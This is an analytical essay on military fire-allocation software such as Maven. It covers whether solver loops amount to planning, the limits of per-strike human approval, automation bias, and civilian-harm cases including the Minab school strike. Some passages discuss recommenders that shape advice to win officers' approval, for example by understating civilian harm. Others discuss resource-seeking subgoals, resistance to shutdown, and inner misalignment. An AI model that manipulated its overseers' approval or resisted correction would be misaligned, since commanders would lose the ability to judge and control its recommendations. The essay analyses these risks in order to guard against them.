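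Some of this applies only to software far more capable than a fire allocator. A solver has no model of the officer who reads its output, so it can't choose an explanation to influence that officer. Even without that ability, allocators already have the difficulties with search and explanation. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not made much progress on stating precisely what is gained when a human approves a machine's suggestion.

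A commenter named futo questioned the example itself. If enough drivers use Google Maps, it can serve them better by coordinating their routes, which will shape the city's traffic. Each driver sees one route and learns nothing about what the program is doing across the city, and someone who checks the routes one by one will find nothing wrong with any of them. This coordination is closer to force-wide allocation than anything in the main exchange. A driver who gets a slower route to keep a bridge clear for others is like a target assigned its second-best weapon because the best one is more useful against another target.

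### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes meeting broad needs with many specialized services instead of one general agent. Each service has a limited task, and people can combine, compare or replace them. Drexler argues that strong optimization doesn't always increase risk. If an objective is limited in space, time and scope, effects beyond those limits add nothing to the score, so the program doesn't optimize for them. If the objective also penalizes resource use and unwanted effects on people, better optimization reduces both.

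A fire allocator that uses the standard formula meets Drexler's conditions for such a service on scope but not on cost. A static solver works from a fixed list of targets and a fixed stock of weapons, and it stops when it has an answer. But the formula includes no penalty for using weapons or harming civilians, and one result is that it has no rule for when to stop assigning weapons. Adding penalties requires only familiar mathematics, but someone has to decide what they should be.

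Drexler also explains how to keep advice from becoming manipulation. A program can choose advice for the results it would have if the user accepted it, or it can weigh those results by how likely the user is to accept. Suppose that plan X would destroy an expected value of 12 and plan Y 11, and that officers would accept X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.9. If a rejected plan destroys nothing, the first method recommends X, while the second recommends Y because 9.9 is greater than 7.2.

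| | Value if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Value including the chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 12 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| Plan Y | 11 | 0.9 | 9.9 |

A program that scores plans as if officers will accept them recommends X, and making X look more attractive would not raise its score. A program that includes the chance of rejection recommends Y, and anything that made officers more likely to agree, such as an underestimate of civilian harm, would raise Y's score. The standard assignment formula has no term for acceptance, which is a safety advantage. A company could lose this advantage without noticing if it trained a recommender on how often officers select the top match. Drexler expects competition to push companies toward giving the advice people like best, even when other advice would be better.

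Drexler also suggests having one service propose a plan and a separate one criticize it, which would be easy to adopt. For an allocator, the critic could be a short program that lists every target the plan leaves out and what the plan would give up by including it.

Drexler's division of labour between people and machines is harder to apply. Drexler expects AI systems to take over tactical decisions, such as launching defensive missiles, because these must be made quickly, while senior people keep strategic decisions, which they have time to consider. Fire allocation is both tactical and strategic. Each pairing is tactical, but thousands of pairings over a month make up most of a campaign. If time is short, Drexler writes, a leader could choose by instinct from a set of "presumably excellent options". That is reasonable only if the options are excellent. In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment,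 the software's plans had subtle errors that only an expert was likely to catch.

### Arithmetic under orders

One argument for calling allocation mere arithmetic is that people set the inputs. They approve the targets, supply or accept the values, estimate what the weapons will do and set the limits. Those inputs fix the best possible score, and a person with enough time could find an allocation that achieves it by hand. Similarly, a spreadsheet that adds up a budget isn't making fiscal policy. The output also lacks most of what an air staff puts into a plan, including tankers, escorts and timing. Calling the calculation planning can also do harm, because a commander who says that the software planned the strikes can blame it for choices that people made when they set the inputs.

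The problem with this argument is that planning programs do arithmetic too, so if arithmetic ruled out planning, no computer would ever have planned anything. In the simplest form of automated planning, as Nau's 2013 slides explain, a program searches for a path through a graph whose points are situations and whose connections are actions. Some planners translate the problem into an integer program and pass it to a commercial solver such as CPLEX, the same general kind of software that solves weapon-target assignment. Even when each step is easy, the number of possible states can be enormous. Nau's example of a harbour with five locations, three robot vehicles and 100 containers has 10²⁷⁷.

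The orders also determine less than the argument suggests, because several quite different plans can fit the same ranking of targets. The target values determine which plan the solver picks, but the people who enter those values may not be able to predict that choice, which is why they use a solver.

Before solvers were introduced, officers argued over nominations and decided which targets had to wait, and the military called this planning. If a program now produces the same list from the same guidance, those decisions still get made, and making them faster seems no reason to stop calling them planning.

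The argument that allocation is only arithmetic is persuasive about responsibility, because only the people who chose or accepted the target values can be held responsible for them. But the argument that allocation is planning better describes what the software does whenever the solver can leave a target out. "Only arithmetic" is close to the truth for a ranker, or for an allocator that must strike every target on a fixed list with a fixed number of weapons.

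### When no single part makes the plan

The loop is a harder case because it can be built entirely from parts that don't look ahead. In the example with A, B and C, the first round sends two weapons to A and two to B. C gets none because a first weapon there would add only 1, while the second weapon on B adds 1.5. Damage reports, which we can assume are correct, then arrive along with four new weapons, and the solver runs again on the remaining targets.

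| After the first round | Probability | Best use of the four new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both destroyed | 56.25% | Four on C |
| Only A survives | 18.75% | Three on A, one on C |
| Only B survives | 18.75% | Three on B, one on C |
| A and B both survive | 6.25% | Two on A, two on B |

If A and B are both gone, the software recommends firing all four weapons at C. Nobody has raised C's value, which is still 2. It tops the list because the targets above it are gone. C gets at least one weapon in every case but the last, so anyone who knew about the resupply could have calculated on the first day that the loop had about a 94 percent chance of recommending an attack on C. The officer who approved the first round saw four shots at A and B and no mention of C.

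A dynamic solver that accounted for the four new weapons and planned both rounds together would make the same choices as the static solver in the first round and in every case in the table, for an expected 16.8 out of a possible 18. The static solver has no information about a second round, yet running it in a loop gives the same result here as planning ahead. The results would differ in the earlier example, where the force should hold one weapon for a later target but a loop of static solvers would fire both at once. Still, the match between the two solvers here shows that we can't infer how far ahead a system effectively plans from how far ahead each part plans.

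The steps in this example are plausible. Klare reports that Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. The manual air tasking cycle is also a loop, because mission reports feed into the next day's target list, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. But in that cycle, C would have to pass through a nomination meeting, where someone could ask why it was on the list.

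Several of the definitions allow a combination of parts to plan when no part does. Carlsmith allows that many interacting systems, none of which plans in this sense, could together make up an agentic planner. Kenton and colleagues point out that some reinforcement learning systems consist of non-agentic components, trained in separate phases with different goals, that together behave as if they pursue a goal. Nau's 2025 slides give an example based on the port of Bremen, which imports and exports cars. Separate managers handle registration, storage and release in different ways. Most of the planning happens as conditions change, and no component holds a complete plan.

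Drexler is more sceptical of treating a set of services as one agent. There is no standard way to combine the aims of several agents, and an outsider can deal with one component without going through the others, which is impossible with a single agent. This is useful in a targeting loop because a commander can change the relisting program without changing the solver. But Drexler also considers the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour a real concern, and expects harmful interactions between services to be routine.

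Whether the loop is an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense depends on whether damage reports correct its kill probabilities or only update its list of survivors. Suppose the enemy has secretly reinforced B, so that the true kill probability is 0.1, and that B survives the first round while A doesn't. If the reports update only the list of survivors, the solver still uses 0.5 and sends three weapons to B and one to C. It would keep making the same mistake for as long as B survived. Like the thermostat, this loop responds to the state of the world but not to a change in how its actions work. If the reports also correct the kill probabilities, and the software arrives at 0.1, it sends two weapons each to B and C. This loop adapts its policy without anyone updating a table. Engineers would see the correction as a routine improvement, and probably a good one, but it makes the system an agent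 under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

There are three main replies to the claim that such a loop plans. One is that people review its output between steps. The strength of this reply depends on how that review works in practice. It is strong if a person who sees C on the list asks why it is there, and weak if the person checks only that C is a valid target.

Another reply is that guidance can set a minimum gain for each shot. If the commander rules out any shot that adds less than 1.2, the loop never fires at C, and in the most likely case it stops after one round with all four new weapons unused. This is the most convincing reply, because someone has then decided about C before the first shot. But it requires target values to stay the same from round to round. If the relisting software scores targets relative to one another, it could give C a value of 10 once C is the most important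 target left, and the first three shots at C would then meet the minimum.

The last reply is that the parts share no learned goal. It is true that nobody trained the solver, the assessment program or the relisting program to work through the list to its end, and that none of them contains that aim. This greatly affects what kind of danger the loop poses, but not whether C gets attacked. The loop selects actions over time in response to predicted and observed results, so it functions as a planner even though none of its parts contains a plan.

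### Serious consequences without open-ended goals

Consequential planning here means choosing among actions with serious effects based on their predicted results, regardless of who set the aim. A force-wide allocator can do this without the open-ended goals or resistance to correction that make advanced AI hard to control.

Carlsmith separates the two dangers by comparing accidents with adversaries. A plane crash or a nuclear meltdown can do terrible damage, but the damage is passive, and contamination does not try to avoid cleanup. A capable system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith thinks a system needs both agentic planning and "strategic awareness" to do this, meaning models of the world broad enough to predict the effects of gaining power or of preventing people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the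 Go board.

A hand-written allocator's model contains weapons, targets and probabilities. It has no variable for the operator or the off switch, so no plan can score higher by interfering with either. If the formula is wrong, people can correct it, and the allocator won't try to stop them. Carlsmith observes that the harm from systems that don't seek power is more easily limited by the power they already have. That is less reassuring for an allocator than for most software, because an allocator may already control every weapon in the force.

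Acquiring resources, a supposedly advanced trait, appears even in the simple mathematics. Researchers expect resources to be useful for many different goals, and Kenton and colleagues give acquiring them as an example of a dangerous subgoal. In the first round of the example, a fifth weapon would add 1.25. If a designer let the solver request more weapons, with a penalty of less than 1.25 for each, the formula would lead it to request one, even though it has no drive to accumulate. An ordinary allocator doesn't gather resources because its list of permitted actions is short, but designers can lengthen that list one useful feature at a time.

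Learned components raise a different problem. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer alignment (whether the objective that programmers specify matches what they intend) from inner alignment (whether a trained system that optimizes for something has the specified objective). In their example, a program learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors, it might go to the doors or to other objects that are red. A hand-written solver can fail only in the outer sense, because its objective is the formula in the code. A program that learned to assign values to targets in exercises where every headquarters had a tall antenna could fail in the inner sense, by giving high values to antennas.

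| Concern about advanced AI | Hand-written allocator or loop | Loop with learned parts |
|---|---|---|
| The written objective differs from what people intended | Applies | Applies |
| The system acquires an objective that nobody wrote | Does not apply | Possible |
| It shapes advice to win approval | Does not apply if the formula ignores acceptance | Possible, especially if training rewards acceptance |
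| It gathers resources | Only if requests are among its actions | Depends on the actions it can take |
| It pursues an open-ended goal | No, but the loop may never end if the list keeps refilling | Possible |
| It resists correction or shutdown | Does not apply | Depends on how broad its model is and whether it uses that model to plan |

The right-hand column matters more as language models take over parts of the loop. Agent Network, for example, uses AI agents to monitor intelligence and propose options. Such an agent could call a conventional solver to pair weapons with targets, and that solver would be as limited as before. But the agent that chose the targets and their values would have a far broader model of the world, including the people who supervise it. Inspecting the solver would reveal little about this agent, which is the part of the system Carlsmith's warning concerns.

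## Does approving each strike amount to approving the plan?

Officials usually answer concerns about targeting software by saying that a person approves every strike. Suppose that is always true, and that the reviewer is careful and has a lawyer at hand. Shown one weapon and one target, the reviewer can judge whether the target is lawful, whether the intelligence looks recent, and whether the weapon and the expected civilian harm are acceptable. But the reviewer can't tell from that pair how else the weapon could have been used.

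The force in the earlier example has four identical weapons, each with a kill probability of 0.5, and faces targets A, B and C, worth 10, 6 and 4. There are 15 ways to divide the weapons among the targets, and the best sends two to A and one each to B and C. An alert reviewer might question a plan that fired all four at C, but would find it much harder to question a second weapon on B or a first on C, because both are reasonable shots. If the reviewer would approve either one, the choice between them is made by the solver, which compares the total expected value destroyed, 12.0 with the second weapon on B and 12.5 with the first on C.

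Refusing a shot changes the plan, but the reviewer can't see how. If the reviewer refuses the shot at C and the solver runs again, it assigns the weapon to B, so a reviewer who refused in order to save ammunition would save none.

The gap between approving each strike and approving the plan can affect civilians as well as efficiency. Suppose two bridges lead to a hospital. One reviewer approves attacking the first bridge because ambulances can use the second, and another approves attacking the second because ambulances can use the first. Each judgement is sound on the facts the reviewer has, but the two attacks together cut off the hospital.

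### What the commander approved earlier

Defenders of current practice can reply that the people who review single strikes were never meant to judge the plan. The commander sets objectives and priorities beforehand, and in the air tasking cycle senior officers approve the whole target list and the whole attack plan, so a lieutenant who checks one strike shouldn't have to reargue the campaign. This division of labour is sensible and much older than the software.

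Approving the guidance amounts to approving the plan only as far as the guidance determines the plan, and a ranking of A, B and C fits four different plans. If the commander has also approved the values 10, 6 and 4 and the formula, these do determine the plan, but the commander may have approved them without having thought of the plan they produce. That approval may be enough to make the commander responsible for the result, but it doesn't mean that anyone considered leaving B with an even chance of survival.

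Reviewing the whole plan works better for air power than for artillery or dynamic targeting, because an air plan exists about a day before execution and the people who nominated targets can argue for them. If software recalculates the assignment whenever a unit moves or a damage report arrives, the commander approves a plan that may last only minutes. Even a fixed plan can be too long to read, in which case the commander approves a summary. A summary that lists only the planned strikes leaves out the same information as a single weapon-target pair.

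Approving each strike also can't establish whether the strikes together achieve the campaign's aim. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory in the Iran war. O'Connor also cites an Axios report that Admiral Cooper told the White House in July that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", while the war went on. Under the standard formula, a campaign that works through its target list scores close to perfect. The report shows how far a high score can be from what a commander wanted, though it isn't evidence that software drove the campaign down the list.

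### Seconds per decision

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Army leaders hoped the software would let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. The corps ran its targeting cell with about 20 people. If they divided the decisions among themselves and worked in parallel, each decision could get 72 seconds of one person's time.

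The figure of 1,000 is a goal, and nobody has shown that a unit can meet it. It includes targets that the unit dismisses, and it may require more reviewers than one cell has. If the cell dismissed 900 of the 1,000 after 20 person-seconds each, it would have nine person-minutes for each of the remaining 100. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander could then each spend three minutes on every strike, which is enough time to read a short file but not to question it.

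According to Probasco, the 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. Much of the difference must be clerical work that is no loss, such as moving data between systems by hand. But cutting staff a hundredfold also removes people who might have noticed something odd.

| Rate | Average time per target or decision |
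|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions an hour (the Army's aim) | 3.6 seconds |
| 1,000 strikes in a day (Iran, first 24 hours) | 86 seconds |
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days (Iran) | About 4 minutes |

The rows for Iran count strikes instead of decisions, and staff had prepared many of those targets long before the war, so the rows do not give review times. They do show that the Army's aim is 24 times the pace of the opening day. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators' time to review intelligence was already "exceedingly small". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 went further, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that AI supports.

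An allocator can reduce the time available to review each target by adding more targets to the plan. If a staff has 100 hours for reviews, a plan with 200 targets leaves 30 minutes for each, and one with 1,000 targets leaves six minutes. The standard formula has no rule for when to stop firing, so it tends to produce the longer plan, and it doesn't account for the lost review time. A designer could fix this by capping the number of targets at what the staff can properly review.

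### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft in an imagined military setting and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most.

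So a short introduction to AI could make a reviewer worse at resisting it, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. The participants were members of the public, and officers who do this work every day may behave differently.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested how people respond to a robot's advice on whether to kill. Participants saw images briefly, decided whether each showed enemies or civilians, and then heard the robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its opinion carried no information. Participants still reversed their decisions in most cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially. The images were deliberately hard to judge, which makes the deference more understandable, but targeting staff also work with unclear images.

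Both experiments tested identification, where there is a right answer that a participant might see, rather than advice on allocation. Every shot in a bad allocation can be good on its own, and a reviewer can spot the mistake only by comparing the allocation with a better one they haven't seen. People probably catch such mistakes no more often than they catch a wrongly labelled aircraft, but neither experiment measured this.

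The US Air Force's DASH experiments came closer to the task, but their published results don't include the relevant figure, which is how often an officer accepted a bad plan from the software.

The harm from automation bias also depends on how good the advice is. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. The system has probably improved since then. These figures also cover only identification, and the Pentagon has published nothing similar for weapon recommendations.

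A test of whether reviewers catch bad allocation advice would be easy to design. One group would see only the recommended weapon-target pairs, and another would also see the targets left out and the next-best plan. The organizers would slip in some plans a quarter worse than the best one and count how many each group caught. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

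### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm in wars, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other death counts range from about 150 to 175. The school was fewer than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

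Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were accurate and guided, and had not gone astray. The missiles therefore appear to have hit what someone aimed them at, and the mistake was in the choice of target.

Early accounts blamed people and old data. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quotes former officers who thought the base had probably been on a list the US had built over decades. Reviewers would normally have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They would have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images only if something had looked wrong, and a reviewer with an outdated file would have had little reason to ask.

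In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account from officials involved in the unreleased investigation. Erfan (2026) summarizes it in a newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline is stronger than the findings, which list reliance on AI as one of several causes.

| Reported cause | What officials told Bloomberg | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
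| Outdated data | Databases still listed the site as military, though a 2018 image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings | Who last checked the entry, and when |
| Unconnected systems | An analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a system with no link to the main database | Whether anyone else ever read the note |
| Staff cuts | Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such official reviewed the site | Whether a full team would have reviewed it |
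| Reliance on Maven | Some staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence | Whether Maven proposed or ranked the target, or chose its weapon |

The 2019 note shows that someone in the US government had noticed that the building had become a school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. That check would have taken little effort in this case.

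The accounts from March and September are compatible. No algorithm created the old entry in 2026, but officials told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Someone might have found the mistake in those hours. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups the strike with two in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. The US military has long made mistakes like this, but faster targeting may allow it to make them more often.

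Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Erfan reports that the company later gave Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. Some staff had apparently believed that Maven already had this function. Adding it suggests that the check was feasible, though it is not an admission of fault.

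The official findings may settle some of this, but the public has not seen them. Lawmakers cited by KEYT say that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and that the command has held it since. AP (2026) reported in July that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, and Airwars notes that the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after November 3 at the earliest. The report was still unreleased when O'Connor wrote on November 26.

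A reviewer needed only information about one building to prevent the Minab strike, so it was the kind of mistake that reviewing strikes one at a time is supposed to catch. If this review can fail when the evidence includes a visible playground, we shouldn't expect it to catch a poor tradeoff between two valid targets, for which the reviewer has no evidence.

### Early Maven in Somalia

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examines what happened to civilians when Project Maven's first algorithms reached the field. Airwars published the study with The Intercept on November 18, 2026. It compares Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven arrived at a US special forces base in Somalia, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. The main figures below are from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the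 last row is calculated from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the first period had only 64 strikes, so a difference of that size could well be due to chance.

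Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the conditions for a strike. The study names this as another factor. It also can't compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones used AI. Even the total number of strikes in Iraq and Syria is classified.

The study concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this cautious conclusion, but not the stronger claim that Maven caused the extra deaths, which some people will infer from the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

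Shabibi also describes a strike during the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said the three were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

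Neither the Minab case nor the Somalia case isolates the effect of weapon allocation. The 2017 version of Maven detected objects in video and did not recommend weapons. At Minab, the known errors happened before anyone paired a missile with the building. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Checking an allocation would require a record of the alternatives, which a list of strikes does not provide.

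### Showing what the plan gives up

A solver can produce much of the missing information by rerunning with small changes. In the example, a fifth weapon would go to B and raise the expected value destroyed from 12.5 to 14.0, so one more weapon is worth 1.5. With one weapon fewer, the force would drop C, and the expected value destroyed would fall by 2. A commander can use these two numbers to decide whether to ask for more ammunition or give some away. If another unit could gain more than 2 with one of the four weapons, that unit should have it.

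The same method calculates how much each refusal weakens the plan. In each row below, the solver excludes one thing and finds the best use for the freed weapons.

| The reviewer refuses | Best remaining plan (A, B, C) | Expected value destroyed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 1, 1 | 12.5 | |
| The attack on C | 2, 2, 0 | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| The second weapon on A | 1, 2, 1 | 11.5 | 1.0 |
| The attack on B | 3, 0, 1 | 10.75 | 1.75 |
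| Any attack on A | 0, 2, 2 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

Leaving C alone lowers the plan's value by only 4 percent. An officer who has doubts about C, perhaps because the intelligence is old, can see from the table that dropping the strike would make little difference to the plan. Without the table, the same officer sees a valid target and a suitable weapon, and may assume that dropping the strike would harm the operation.

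Near-optimal plans also show which parts of a recommendation are needed for a high score. In a method operations researchers call modelling to generate alternatives, software searches for plans that score almost as well as the best one but differ from it as much as possible. Only four of the 15 plans in the example score within 10 percent of the best. All four attack A and B, but two leave C alone. The attack on C is therefore closer to an option than a requirement, though on a list of approved shots it looks as definite as the attacks on A and B.

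Software can also calculate switching points for every target, like those found earlier for C. Each range below comes from changing one number while keeping the others fixed.

| Target | Value entered | The plan stays the same if the value is | Or if the kill probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 to 16 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| B | 6 | 2.5 to 8 | At least 0.21 |
| C | 4 | 3 to 10 | At least 0.375 |

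The staff should spend their time on C, because it would drop out of the plan if its value fell by a quarter. The value of A could be 40 percent lower or 60 percent higher without changing the plan. The plan would change if A's kill probability rose above 0.82, because the first weapon would then be so likely to succeed that the second would do more good at B.

Such ranges can create false confidence when several estimates are wrong at once. If B is really worth 7 and C is worth 3.4, both values are within their ranges, but the best plan drops C. A solver can also test combinations of values, but there are too many to test them all, so staff would have to choose the ones that seem plausible.

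Rerunning the solver without each target in turn can still be feasible for larger problems. If a solver needs two seconds for a plan with 500 targets, the reruns take about 17 minutes, which fits easily into a 72-hour cycle. They don't fit into 3.6 seconds, so a fast system would have to show a few precomputed results for each weapon-target pair, such as how much worse the plan would be if the pair were refused and which target would get the weapon instead.

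A busy officer may ignore those numbers as well. A display with ten extra figures for every strike could make review worse by hiding the one that matters. A better display would show only the close calls, such as strikes that the force could drop and lose less than 5 percent of the total. In the example, the reviewer would see only C.

### Signatures, logs and tests

Displaying the trades helps whoever reviews a plan, but someone also has to approve the numbers behind it. A commander could sign a page that states the objective, the target values, the limits on civilian harm, the cost of a weapon and the result that counts as enough. Signing the values alone would mean little, because few people can tell what 10, 6 and 4 imply. The page should also state a few consequences in plain words, such as "we accept a one in four chance that A survives in order to attack C".

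These numbers change during a war, so a log should record which version of them produced each plan. If an analyst lowers C's value to 2.9 at noon, C drops out of the afternoon's plan, and without a log nobody can find out why. The log should also record the kill probabilities, the version of the solver, and the order of the targets, since the order can decide a tie. It should include what the reviewer saw and how they answered. An investigator could then run the solver again, confirm that it produces the same plan, and change one input at a time to see which mattered.

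Testing is harder for an allocator than for an image classifier, because nobody has a file of correct answers for large problems. Testers can instead check how the answer changes when they change the question:

- Listing the targets in a different order should not change the total.
- Raising the value of C should never take weapons away from C.
- An extra weapon should never lower the expected value destroyed.
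- If two limits conflict, the software should report the conflict and not quietly break one of them.
- With a hundred weapons and three targets, the software should stop firing once it reaches the result that the commander asked for.

The standard formula fails the last test. A set of scenarios should also include old target files, decoys and shots that miss for the same reason, since the usual models assume these problems don't occur. Running the same set after every update would show whether a new version makes different trade-offs, even if its average score has improved.

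The Defense Department's 2020 AI principles call for "traceable" systems, with methods and data sources that people can audit. Its policy on autonomy in weapons requires realistic testing, but it is written for weapons, so it fits planning software poorly. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends documentation and testing but is voluntary. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) includes a control on event logs, which binds only organizations that adopt it.

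| Measure | Closest existing requirement or practice |
|---|---|
| List the targets left out | Air Force doctrine calls for telling whoever nominated a target that it was not attacked |
| Show weapon prices, near-optimal plans and switching points | None in these documents |
| Sign-off on the objective and weights | Commanders approve guidance in words and target lists, but these documents don't require approval of the formula |
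| Log the versions | General requirements for traceability and event logs, with nothing specific to target values |
| Test on scenario sets | Military exercises and general requirements for testing |

The exercises are the most developed practice on this list. In Scarlet Dragon, soldiers and developers tested new versions of Maven every 90 days. Probasco recounts that soldiers noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. An allocator would benefit from the same routine. But General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, and you can't tell whether an allocator has made a bad trade by measuring speed.

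*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit or account publicly after grave civilian harm. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them. The same is probably true of features that show what a plan gives up. These features need little new mathematics, and a buyer could require them in the next contract.
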